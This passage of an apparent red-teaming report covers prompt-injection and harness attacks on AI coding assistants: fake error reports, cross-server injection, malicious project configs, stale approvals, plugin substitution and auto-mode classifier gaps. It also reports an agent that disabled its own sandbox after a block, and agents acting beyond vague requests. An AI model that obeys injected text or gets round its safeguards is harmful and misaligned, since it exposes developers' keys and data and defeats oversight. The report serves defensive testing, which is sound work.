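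To measure the risk, they wrote 792 malicious prompts covering 130 tools, based on the reported flaws. Many were disguised with jailbreak techniques such as role-play. They tested the prompts on GPT-4o, released in 2024. With the original tool descriptions and no other defence, 56.61% of attempts succeeded, and 63.89% of the prompts succeeded at least once.

Their defence, SpellSmith, works without changing the server's code. It first uses a tool's name, description and schema to estimate which inputs could be dangerous. It then rewrites the description to name the risk and state which requests the model should reject. Finally, it adds a reflection step where the model reconsiders the user's intent, the choice of tool and the proposed arguments before making the call. Shi and colleagues tested the parts separately and together.

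| Warning in the tool description | Attempts that succeeded without reflection | Attempts that succeeded with reflection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.61% | 2.19% |
| General warning about taint-style flaws | 21.63% | 0.67% |
| Warning about the wrong flaw | 9.89% | 0.17% |
| Warning about the risk SpellSmith identified | 6.69% | 0.04% |

The percentages are consistent with three attempts per prompt, or 2,376 attempts in all. If so, the full defence let through only one attack. Reflection alone cut the attack success rate from 56.61% to 2.19%, much lower than the best warning achieved alone.

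Oddly, warning the model about a flaw the tool didn't have protected it better than an accurate but general warning. This suggests that part of the benefit came from making the model more suspicious of the tool, whatever the reason given. A more suspicious model might also refuse legitimate work, but the published experiments measured only attacks. By that measure, a defence that refused every tool call would look perfect, with no successful attacks. A red team that wants to recommend SpellSmith should run ordinary tasks alongside the hostile ones.

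The 56.61% also comes from attacks in which the attacker's words were in the user's own prompt, so it doesn't measure indirect prompt injection. At the hotel company, the developers write the prompts, and an outsider would first have to get hostile text into something the assistant reads. Trend Micro's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* warns that untrusted data can trigger long-dormant flaws in back-end tools this way. For example, a guest's error report in the tracker might lead the model to pass a dangerous value to the database server. The tracker would be the carrying server and the database the exploitable one. Both steps would have to work, so the attack's success rate could be much lower than 56.61%.

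Repairing the code is more dependable than rewriting the description because it protects every product that connects, including those whose models ignore warnings. But repairs can be slow and incomplete. Those that Shi and colleagues could examine changed about 204 lines of code on average, and four of 41 left the flaw exploitable. When maintainers fixed a flaw, they took an average of 37 days. A better description may be a reasonable stopgap in the meantime.

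### Honest servers that carry an attacker's text

An outsider can put instructions into Sentry, an error tracker that many software companies use, much as the hotel guest can type them into a booking form. A website that uses Sentry includes a public key, called a DSN, which lets visitors' browsers send in crash reports. Anyone can copy the key from the page's code and submit a false report. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (June 2026) describes using such reports to take over coding assistants.

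Tenet's researchers formatted the false report to make part of it look like Sentry's own advice on resolving the error. When a developer asked the assistant to fix outstanding Sentry issues, Sentry's MCP server returned the report, and the assistant ran the software package that the fake advice recommended. The package had the developer's permissions, so it could access cloud keys and code-host tokens. The attack exploited the assumption that text in an error report describes an error, and Sentry's server worked correctly throughout.

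Three numbers from this work have circulated widely, and they measure different things.

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 2,388 organisations | Those with public keys that accept injected reports | Whether a coding assistant reads the reports |
| More than 100 organisations | Those where an assistant acted on a report in Tenet's tests | How many assistants read one and ignored it |
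| 85% | Successful attacks | The number of attempts and the settings |

The last figure is the least certain. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* gives it as the rate across popular assistants, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Readers can't compare it with the rates Huang and colleagues measured without knowing the number of attempts, the model versions and the permission modes.

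Tenet sells security for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in both the problem and the remedy. It argues that only monitoring the assistant while it runs can catch the attack, and it has released a tool to help, according to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*. Tenet's commercial interest is a reason to want the attack reproduced independently, but not to dismiss it. The attack relies on a key that Sentry describes as safe to publish, and a red team can test it in an afternoon with a trial account.

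Most of what is publicly known about Sentry's response comes from Tenet, whose account Forkast relays. Tenet says Sentry acknowledged the report on 3 June, the day it arrived, but declined to make a fundamental fix and called the problem "technically not defensible". Sentry did add a filter that blocks one string from Tenet's tests.

Sentry has a point that fake crash reports are hard to block, because its service has to accept crashes from strangers' browsers and can't reliably tell an invented crash from a real one. A filter for one string won't stop an attacker who rewords the report. But Sentry controls how its MCP server presents reports to the model, and it could clearly separate visitors' text from its own guidance. This would make the guidance harder to imitate, which would reduce the risk but not remove it. Tenet says that assistants ran its code even when explicitly told to ignore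 untrusted data.

Sentry's earlier post, *Your agent can't fix what it can't see*, advises customers to let an assistant draft a repair and have a person approve it. Approval is a sensible way to catch a bad repair, but it comes too late to stop Tenet's attack, because the assistant runs the hostile package on the developer's machine while it is still investigating the error.

Forkast points out that other MCP servers share this problem with Sentry's, because they also return data that outsiders can influence. Hostile text can become more convincing if another AI system processes it before it reaches the assistant. SecurityWeek describes later work by Tenet in which Seer, Sentry's own AI agent, read a planted report and presented the false repair as its own recommendation. The coding assistant followed that recommendation and ran the attacker's code. Labelling visitors' text as untrusted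 would not stop this attack unless Seer's summary kept the label.

To test a server that carries text from outsiders, the red team should submit its text through the same form or key an outsider would use, then let the service store, shorten and format it. Some attacks will fail because the service strips out formatting or cuts off long messages. This processing is part of the product's protection, and a test that bypasses the service would miss it.

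### Several servers at once

Because one conversation links all the connected servers, a server that can't reach the bookings database can still send text that leads the model to query it. In a cross-server attack, hostile text from one server causes the model to misuse another server's tools or pass one server's data to another. Each server may handle its own requests properly, so its logs can look normal.

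Maloyan and Namiot measured how often attacks succeeded as more servers were connected, with the attacker controlling only one of them. Attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time with one server, 58.4% with two, 67.1% with three and 78.3% with five. With five servers, the attacker also interfered with other servers' operations 72.4% of the time.

The researchers drew on 847 attack scenarios. Of these, 710 came from two existing collections of agent attacks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, and 137 were new and aimed at MCP. They placed the collections' tools behind MCP servers for files, code repositories, databases and messaging, and added a hostile server of their own. They ran the attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all from 2024.

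The paper doesn't explain how the researchers judged success, how many times they ran each scenario or how large the margin of error is. They might have counted an attack as successful when the model proposed a harmful call, or only when data actually left the system, and the two rules could give very different rates. It is also unclear whether every row in the server comparison used the same attacks. The 47.8% rate for one server matches the paper's rate for indirect injection through stored content. If the single-server row includes only those attacks while the other rows include cross-server attacks, part of the rise comes from changing the attacks and not from adding servers.

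Other figures in the paper conflict. The abstract reports that MCP raises attack success by 23% to 41% compared with connecting the same tools directly, but the results table shows rises of 16.6, 23.7 and 41.6 percentage points for the three kinds of attack. The proposed defence, AttestMCP, asks the user before data moves between servers, and the paper reports that it cuts the success rate of cross-server attacks from 61.3% to 8.7%. But elsewhere the paper gives a rate of 31.7% for asking the user and 8.7% for forbidding such movement.

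That discrepancy matters for anyone choosing a defence, because a complete ban also blocks normal work, such as reading a settings file through one server and then querying a database through another. The assistant finished 94.2% of ordinary tasks with no isolation, 87.4% when it had to ask the user and 61.8% under the ban. An instruction in the system prompt never to pass data between servers without confirmation helped less, and cross-server attacks still succeeded 47.2% of the time.

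An increase with server count is still plausible, because more servers give a misled model more data to steal and more ways to send it out. But the reported rise from 47.8% to 78.3% is too poorly documented for a red team to use in estimating its own risk. Huang and colleagues offer no alternative figure, because they left attacks between servers for later work.

A red team can measure the effect on its own product more cleanly by keeping the user's task, the hostile text, the harm and the model fixed while connecting honest servers one at a time. At the hotel company, the first runs might connect only the error tracker and the code host, and use a false crash report containing an instruction to post private code in a public issue. Adding the documentation search and then the team chat would show whether extra tools alone make the model easier or harder to mislead. Adding the database would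 make a new harm possible, the theft of guests' details. The team would count that as a separate scenario, because otherwise a rise in the success rate could simply mean that the attacker had more to steal.

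## What can fail in the program around the model?

Even if a company connects only non-malicious servers, faults in the harness can put its developers at risk. The harness starts helper programs, records approvals, stores settings and selects which actions need a check. Researchers found faults in all of these functions during 2025 and 2026, and in several cases the model could not have prevented the harm.

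### Programs that start with the project

A project folder can include the commands that start local MCP servers, so that everyone on a team gets the same tools. If a stranger wrote the project, they also wrote those commands.

Adversa AI's *TrustFall* (May 2026) examines the command-line versions of four assistants. Each one asked the developer once whether to trust the folder. After the developer pressed Enter, a hostile project's servers could start immediately, with the developer's full rights and no sandbox. In Claude Code, the project needed two small files, one to define a server and one to approve it in advance. The server could then read access keys, or source code from other projects, before the model had received a prompt.

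The four prompts gave developers different amounts of information.

| Assistant | Warned about MCP servers | Listed the servers | Preselected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

Before version 2.1, Claude Code's prompt for trusting a folder included a warning that the project's MCP file could run code, and developers could trust the folder with MCP switched off. The later prompt gives less information. It reads, "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and states that Claude Code will be able to read, edit and execute files "here". A developer could reasonably take "here" to mean the project folder, but a local MCP server can reach the rest of the disk.

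Anthropic declined the report. It considers accepting the trust prompt to be consent to the project's whole configuration, so in its view a server that starts afterwards doesn't cross a boundary. Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may set the boundary there, but argues that the prompt doesn't tell developers enough for their consent to mean much.

Adversa's best evidence is that Claude Code treated two kinds of project settings differently. If a project's settings tried to switch off permission checks, the version Adversa tested showed a second warning in red, with refusal preselected. It showed no second warning for settings that start servers, even though a hostile server can do harm without the model, whereas switching off checks leads to harm only if the model then takes a harmful action. Anthropic replied that the two settings act on different surfaces and that the red warning is an extra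 layer of defence on one of them. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a stricter rule in later releases, where a project's settings can't switch a session into auto mode or turn off permission checks at all.

Codex also reviews one kind of start-up code more than another. Datadog Security Labs found that once the developer trusted a folder, Codex started the project's local MCP servers before the first request. Hooks went through a second review, but it covered only the hook's definition, not the contents of any file the hook ran.

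Refusing trust isn't always practical. Gal Weizman of the security firm Forever Security says developers "just" accept the prompt because the tools are unusable otherwise. He was discussing his firm's tests of the browsers built into five coding products, which Help Net Security describes in *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026). In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, one click on a page stored in a hostile project could expose files anywhere on the disk. Claude Desktop and VS Code restricted such pages to the project folder, but the restriction didn't cover background scripts that the pages launched.

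Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's report, citing the trust prompt. Anthropic accepted a report from another firm, Noma Security, that arrived a day later. Codex and VS Code still had no fix on 29 October, and OpenAI had not answered Forever's July report. A red team could have found this fault by placing a marked file outside the project, opening the project's pages as a developer would, and checking whether the file's contents reached a server the team controlled.

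### Why no prompt appears on a build server

Companies commonly run Claude Code on a build server through Anthropic's official GitHub Action, a ready-made component for GitHub's automation service. The action calls Claude Code through a programming interface, so there is no terminal to show the trust prompt in, and Claude Code skips it. The action also enables the project's MCP servers automatically, so an attacker only has to supply the server definition.

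If the hotel company ran this component on every proposed change, a stranger could propose a change that adds a new server. Once the build began, the server could read any password or signing key available to that run. Adversa AI tried this on its own repository and received a planted key seconds after the run started.

Anthropic's argument from consent is much weaker here, because nobody has answered a prompt. Adversa recommends running the assistant only on code that someone has reviewed, keeping production keys away from it, and requiring a person to review any proposed change to the server list. On laptops, administrators can impose central settings that a project can't override. According to Anthropic's documentation, they can deploy a fixed set of servers or filter the ones that developers add. But Alex Polyakov, Adversa's chief technology officer, says in Help Net Security's *One keypress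 is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* that he has rarely seen companies use these controls securely.

A model can still stop some attacks on build servers. Pillar Security describes a campaign in which an attacker replaced a project's instruction file with hostile text, hoping to make the Claude Code instance that reviewed proposed changes follow it. Claude Code detected the injection and refused it within 82 seconds. It could refuse because this attack, unlike a server's start-up command, had to pass through the model.

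### Two settings flaws and how to test for them

Anthropic fixed earlier cases in which project settings took effect before the developer answered the trust prompt. Check Point Research, a security firm's research group, found two of them, according to *Claude Code Critical Flaws Allowed RCE and API Token Theft* (Apostol, 2026).

In CVE-2025-59536, a project could start MCP servers before the developer agreed to anything. Anthropic fixed this in Claude Code 1.0.111 by making the servers wait for the prompt. In CVE-2026-21852, a project could change the address Claude Code sent its model requests to. An attacker who supplied the address received the developer's API key, the credential used to identify and bill the account, before the prompt appeared. Since version 2.0.65, Claude Code has ignored that setting when it comes from a project.

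In March 2026, Anthropic fixed a third flaw, CVE-2026-33068, which let a project's settings skip the trust prompt. Adversa argues that Anthropic repaired each setting as someone reported it and never reviewed the general practice of letting project files change security settings. The sequence of fixes supports this, although Anthropic may have done reviews it didn't publish.

A red team can look for all of these failures with a harmless MCP server that does nothing except record when it starts.

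| When the team checks | What counts as a failure | Known case the test would have caught |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone answers the prompt | The server starts, or model requests go to a new address | CVE-2025-59536 and CVE-2026-21852 |
| With settings that try to suppress the prompt | The session opens without asking | CVE-2026-33068 |
| After the developer accepts | A server starts that the prompt did not name | TrustFall on a laptop |
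| During a build of an outsider's proposed change | The server starts although nobody approved it | TrustFall on a build server |

The team should add a run in which the developer refuses, to confirm that refusal works. The team should take its evidence from the operating system's records of processes and network connections, because Claude Code's screen did not show that the hostile server was running.

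### Approvals that go stale

A developer approves a folder's contents once, but the harness may rely on that approval for years. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, because the contents can change between the check and the use.

Kev Breen of the security training company Immersive Labs found a vulnerability in Claude Code that could affect anyone who reviews other people's code. The company's *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026) describes the maintainer of a public project who has trusted their own folder for months. A stranger proposes a bug fix, and the maintainer switches to the stranger's version to review it, then opens Claude Code. That version contains a new MCP server definition, and Claude Code starts the server immediately, before the maintainer types a request and whether or not they are signed in.

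Anthropic replied that this was "working as designed". Its trust prompt covers content that later arrives in the folder, including other branches (parallel versions of the code), and a malicious change to a trusted repository is outside the prompt's threat model. Breen agrees that the behaviour fits this threat model but thinks the threat model is wrong, because trusting a repository is different from trusting every change that anyone proposes to it. A careful maintainer could read the proposal on the code host's website first, but one who opens the assistant to help with the review runs the attacker's code before the review begins.

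*Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, by the security firm Mindgard, describes a related attack in which the attacker keeps an approved server's name but replaces its command. Mindgard found that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all ran the new command without asking again. A post by felixbillieres explains that Claude Code did so because it stored the approved server's name and never rechecked the command.

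All three companies closed Mindgard's reports in February 2026 without treating the behaviour as a vulnerability. Anthropic expects developers to catch bad changes in ordinary code review. Google said the behaviour was intended. OpenAI was concerned about approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading prompts that appear too often. Mindgard answers that these files rarely change once a project is set up, so a developer would see very few extra prompts.

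Two other products already ask for approval again when an MCP server's configuration changes. Cursor had the same flaw, CVE-2025-54136, and released a fix 13 days after Check Point Research disclosed it. VS Code asks for confirmation whenever someone adds an MCP server to a project or changes its configuration. Anthropic defended its design to Breen by comparing it with VS Code's folder trust, which also persists when the folder's contents change. That comparison is accurate, but VS Code also has a separate check for changed servers, which Claude Code lacked.

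Breen and Mindgard propose nearly the same fix. For each file that can start a program, the harness would store a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, and ask the user for approval again if the hash changed. Mindgard notes that Codex already computes a hash for project settings, so OpenAI would only need to act on it. Breen concedes that some people would click through the new prompt too.

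A team can test for stale approvals by approving a harmless server, changing its command but not its name, and reopening the project. The team should repeat the test with a server that arrives on another branch. It should also try editing only the script that the command runs, because a fingerprint of the settings file wouldn't detect that change.

### Plugins that differ from the reviewed version

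Red Hat (2026) points out that a developer who installs a plugin consents to everything in it at once, and that every component inherits the developer's permissions. Marketplaces therefore limit what can change through pinning: they review one version of a plugin and record its identifier in git, which tracks versions of code, and the assistant is supposed to install exactly that version.

In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* showed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested a plugin's pinned version but never verified that they had received it. An attacker who controlled the plugin's repository could make git supply different code while the pin still looked intact. In the first three products, the attacker could do this by giving a branch a name that imitated the pinned identifier. Gemini CLI had a separate flaw with the same result.

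Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so once the marketplace moved its pin, the substituted code could reach a developer who had installed a harmless version months earlier, without any action on their part. The attacker had to control the repository, either by publishing a useful plugin and corrupting it later or by taking over someone else's. AIR reports finding 925 skills in use whose maintainers no longer controlled the repositories. The company sells a vetted marketplace, so it benefits from concern about open ones.

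AIR told the vendors in June, and their responses differed widely. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) and IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* describe the situation as of September.

| Product | Developer's response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0 |
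| GitHub Copilot | No fix; GitHub replied that its own site forbids branch names of this kind |
| Gemini CLI | No fix; Google has retired the product and directs users to its successor, Antigravity |

GitHub's reply is correct for plugins stored on GitHub. But Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts, and some of those, including Bitbucket, allow such names. A marketplace could reduce the risk by accepting plugins only from hosts that forbid such names, though this would not help Gemini CLI users.

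A test that installed a plugin from GitHub and confirmed that it worked would have missed the flaw. The team needs its own git server so that it can serve a different version from the one pinned in the marketplace. The team should then compare the installed files with the reviewed ones after installation and again after a background update.

### Changes that survive the session

The failures above begin with files an attacker supplies. An assistant can also write a dangerous setting itself, and that setting may remain after the hostile file is gone.

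Forever Security investigated an attack of this kind after its software stopped a coding assistant on a customer's computer from installing a malicious package. The instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026). A website can save a file there without the user clicking anything, and operating systems don't warn about plain text files as they do about downloaded programs. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a trusted folder, but Downloads becomes trusted once the developer has worked there.

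The file was 13 kilobytes long and resembled a dull set of engineering guidelines. Its length helped because Codex refused short requests to install the package. When researchers opened Codex in the folder and gave it any task, Codex changed its own settings and then installed the package. This happened in more than 90% of attempts, most of which used a harmless substitute for the malware. The changed settings applied to the whole computer, so every later Codex session ran the attacker's command, in any project.

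Claude Code was harder to fool. The researchers wrote a different file, which described a settings change as a company's internal gateway, and Claude Code saved the change about 50% of the time. It then sent its model requests and the developer's login token to the researchers' server, and the researchers used a captured token to take over the account. In about a fifth of tests, they also ran code on the machine within the same session.

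The result resembles CVE-2026-21852, but the method is new. Anthropic had stopped projects from supplying a redirect directly, but in Forever's tests the assistant saved one after reading the project's instructions. Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) reports Forever's view that the problem lies in how coding agents work, not in a bug in one product. The article includes no reply from OpenAI or Anthropic.

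Malware can make the same sort of change without going through a model. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes the Shai-Hulud family of malware, which adds start-up hooks to Claude Code's settings. Removing the infected package may leave the hook in place, so it can still run at the next session.

A red team needs at least two sessions to catch a hostile file that changes the assistant's settings. The team can copy every settings file before the first session, including those outside the project, and check for changes afterwards. It then deletes the hostile file, opens a clean project and records which programs start and where the assistant sends its model requests. If the team stopped after the first session, it might report one bad package and miss a compromise of every later project.

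Saved settings can also cause harm without an attacker. When a developer told Claude Code not to ask again about a command, it could store the exact command in a settings file, including any password typed into it. iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* reports that the security firm Apiiro found 104,185 copies of this file in public GitHub repositories. About 1% of them (1,122) held at least one real secret. Apiiro found 1,379 different secrets in all but didn't test whether they still worked.

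Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that the company was looking into ways to prevent this. He also pointed out that Claude Code tells git to ignore the file when it creates it, so people must have added the exposed copies by hand. A red team would have found the underlying behaviour by running a command containing a fake password, choosing "don't ask again", and searching the disk for the password. A secret scanner would be less reliable, since two common ones each missed more than 40% of the affected files and both missed the same 215 files.

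### How auto mode checks what comes in and what goes out

Permission prompts protect developers only if the developers read them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts, and uses this figure to support auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes two checks in this mode, one on the material the model reads and one on the actions it proposes.

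The incoming check applies when Claude Code retrieves a web page, a file or a tool response. A probe, an automated detector on Anthropic's side of the connection, scans the content for attempts to take control of the model. If the probe finds something suspicious, the system adds a warning before passing the content to the model. The model still receives the content, so the warning reduces the risk only if the model follows it.

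The outgoing check runs when the model proposes an action. The harness first applies the developer's permission rules, but auto mode ignores allow rules broad enough to permit almost any command. A classifier then checks whether the action fits the user's request and whether it is destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the developer's environment. For a code upload, it also checks whether the destination is public or private. The classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service.

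If the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

Each check can catch attacks that the other misses. For example, the probe might miss an instruction in a hotel guest's error report, but the classifier could still stop the assistant from posting customer details publicly. An attack can pass both if the text looks like ordinary documentation and the action looks like part of the job. A red team should log the probe's warnings and the classifier's decisions separately so it can tell which of them stopped an attack.

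### How well the classifier catches dangerous actions

Anthropic compared auto mode with human reviewers by paying 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Testers caught only six of the commands that auto mode allowed. They also became less careful, rejecting about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

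The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have had less reason to be careful than someone with a real database to lose. But the gap is too large for that to explain easily, and it suggests that returning to manual approval would not be a good way to fix auto mode's faults.

Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in real use. In a separate prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned, no attack on auto mode succeeded.

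In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a different weakness, without an attacker. They wrote 128 prompts for routine system administration in which the user's aim was clear but the limits were vague. For example, a request to clean up old files might not specify which ones. Claude Code took 253 state-changing actions in response to these prompts, and the researchers compared auto mode's decision on each action with a reference answer.

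Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Part of the reason is that 93 of the 253 actions (36.8%) were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allowed without sending them to the classifier. Of the 160 actions the classifier assessed, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

The two miss rates show how much the unreviewed edits matter. If a share *u* of the dangerous actions bypasses the classifier, and all of those go through, the overall miss rate is

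*u* + (1 − *u*) × 70.3%.

Setting this equal to 81.0% gives a *u* of about 36%. So even a perfect classifier would have missed more than a third of the dangerous actions in this test, because those actions would never have reached it.

The published miss rates for auto mode vary more than tenfold, mainly because the tests used different actions.

| Test | Dangerous actions in the test | Share missed |
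|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, after the improvements | Synthetic attacks designed to defeat the classifier | 7% |
| Anthropic's study with paid testers | One plainly dangerous command per session | 11% |
| Anthropic's own figure for production traffic | Actions that arose in real use | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues, assessed actions only | Actions beyond what a vague request allowed | 70.3% |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | The same, including unreviewed file edits | 81.0% |

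Ji and colleagues say that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they chose unusually ambiguous tasks. Their result therefore doesn't show that auto mode misses four in five dangerous actions in daily use. But developers do make vague requests, and the gap in coverage exists no matter how often they do.

Auto mode did worst on cleaning up leftover files and records, where it missed 92.9%. When the usual command-line tool was unavailable, Claude Code often edited the underlying state file directly. At the hotel company, if the assistant lacked the tool for removing old test servers, it might delete their entries from a configuration file in the project instead. The next automated run could then shut down the servers, even though the classifier had never assessed a deletion.

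The study dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. In August, Anthropic wrote that "each tool call" goes through the classifier, which would close this gap if that includes edits inside the project. A team can check by setting up a test in which a command and a file edit could each cause the same harmful result. It should give the assistant vague requests as well as hostile ones and score the final state of the files and services.

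### After a check blocks an action

When an assistant's action is blocked, it may try another way that is no safer. In Forever's browser tests, a web page tricked Cursor's agent into asking to run a hidden command, which the developer could approve with one keypress. The sandbox stopped the command, but the agent then disabled the sandbox and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. Help Net Security adds that the attack depended on the model and didn't work every time. Cursor fixed the flaw on 1 October, three weeks after Forever reported it, without replying to the researchers.

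Many tests would end the first time the sandbox blocks an action and count that as a success. A better test lets the session continue, records every later attempt at the same goal, and checks whether the assistant can change the control that stopped it.

The most direct challenge to automated approval is "Friendly Fire", a July 2026 report from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation. It showed that when someone asked Claude Code in auto mode, or Codex in its similar auto-review mode, to check an outside software library for security problems, an attacker could run code on that person's machine. The attack worked on default installations with several current models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The report gives no success rate, and Anthropic has since changed auto mode.

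The researchers, Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov, informed both companies, although the attack fell outside their disclosure policies. They conclude that using such agents for defence may create more risk than it removes. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI disagrees in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*. He blames a common arrangement in which one process reads untrusted material, runs commands and has access to sensitive systems, with only a classifier as protection.

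To catch this failure before release, a red team would give the assistant an ordinary request to review a malicious library, using the default settings on a disposable machine, and log every program that starts. Repeating the review without access to keys or internal services would test Mahammadli's argument, because the attacker's code might still run but the attacker could steal much less. The team should also check whether the code can escape the sandbox, because AI Now's caution about sandboxes applies here and researchers have found flaws in Claude Code's own sandbox.

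## What do developers test before release, and what do they leave out?

Developers run some attacks of their own before release and publish the results in a system card, a document describing a new model's safety tests. The cards mainly report how often a model follows hostile instructions that reach it through a tool. They contain far less about trust prompts, start-up commands, plugins and the other parts of the harness where outside researchers found faults.

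Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has a separate set of coding results. Anthropic published the card on 24 July and has since released newer models, including Opus 5.5, which these results don't cover.

### How Anthropic tests coding

The attacker in this test is Shade, a program from the AI security company Gray Swan. Shade searches for attacks that work and improves through reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards success. It also uses ideas from human attackers.

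Shade first practised on 40 coding scenarios against a set of earlier models. It then attacked Opus 5 in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each, or 8,000 in all. Anthropic reports both attempt-level and scenario-level success rates. It ran the test with and without extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before acting, and with and without the probes that scan incoming content.

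| Model and setting | No added safeguards | With probes |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, with thinking | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
| Opus 5, without thinking | 0.41%, 8 of 40 | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8, with thinking | 7.03%, 23 of 40 | 2.09%, 15 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8, without thinking | 17.44%, 38 of 40 | 4.11%, 26 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5, with thinking | 0.31%, 7 of 40 | 0.09%, 5 of 40 |
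| Mythos 5, with thinking | 0.45%, 8 of 40 | 0.41%, 11 of 40 |

With thinking on and no added safeguards, Opus 5's rate works out to about 45 successes, compared with about 560 for Opus 4.8. Adding probes reduced Opus 5's figure to about 14. Probes helped much less with Mythos 5. Its attempt rate barely changed, and the number of scenarios with a success rose from 8 to 11, perhaps by chance.

Opus 4.8 was much harder to mislead with thinking turned on, but Opus 5 did slightly worse. A customer who turns thinking on or off therefore can't assume that the figure published for the previous setting still applies.

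Anthropic points out that Shade had practised on the exact scenarios and could try 200 times, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up and risks detection with every attempt. But because Shade had trained on earlier models, it may have missed weaknesses peculiar to Opus 5, and the 0.56% partly measures how well old attacks work on a new model. For earlier releases, Anthropic had also run a live bug bounty, which pays people for successful attacks on the latest model. It was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it published the card.

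Anthropic doesn't name the harness or the permission mode it used in the coding test. It does name the harness for its browser test, which ran the model in that of Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product. The model faced attacks in 129 environments, with ten attempts at each, and a program in each environment checked whether the attack had worked. Attacks on Opus 5 with thinking succeeded in 3.70% of attempts without safeguards and in none with auto mode on.

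The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that zero result, which applies only to the browser test with auto mode on. The coding tests used probes but not auto mode's action classifier, so readers of the card can't tell how many of the 14 remaining coding attacks the classifier would have blocked.

An average can also hide a serious weakness in one scenario. Anthropic used Shade for a third test, in which the model operates a computer through its screen. Attacks on Opus 5 with thinking succeeded in 0.54% of attempts, or about 15 out of 2,800. All of the successful attacks were in one of the 14 scenarios, where roughly one attempt in 13 succeeded.

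### A benchmark made from a public competition

Anthropic also reports results on the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark. Gray Swan built it with Anthropic, other model developers, and two government bodies that test AI models: the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It replaced an older Gray Swan benchmark on which Claude models had done so well for several releases that their scores no longer distinguished one model from the next.

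Gray Swan had already run a public red-teaming competition, which Dziemian and colleagues described in a 2026 paper. For the benchmark, human participants attacked leading models in 28 new scenarios covering coding, computer use and other tools. They tried to make a model do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data, destroying data, compromising a system or making an unintended payment. The benchmark's makers removed duplicates and kept 1,130 attacks that worked well across several models. Testers can replay those attacks on any new model and estimate the chance that an attacker succeeds within 1, 10 or 15 attempts.

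An attack on Opus 5 had an estimated 0.2% chance of succeeding in one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The figures were 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8, and 3.1% and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so one attempt on Sol was more likely to succeed than 15 on Opus 5. Outside Anthropic, Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest rate within 15 attempts, at 16.5%.

Anthropic notes that it tested its own models without additional safeguards but tested other companies' models through the public endpoints that customers use, which may or may not include safeguards. The figures may therefore compare models without safeguards to models with them. Any safeguards would have helped Anthropic's competitors, so this difference probably doesn't explain Opus 5's lead. Anthropic also doesn't treat Gemini 3.1 Pro's score as directly comparable, because participants had attacked that model during the competition that supplied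 the attacks.

The benchmark is a fixed set, and Anthropic warns in the same card that such sets can give a false sense of security. The choice of attacks can also change which model looks safer. Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5 in the Shade coding test (0.31% against 0.56%) but worse on the IPI benchmark (5.9% against 2.0% within 15 attempts). The published IPI scores combine coding with the other two kinds of task, so they don't show which model is safer in a coding assistant.

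### When the user is the attacker

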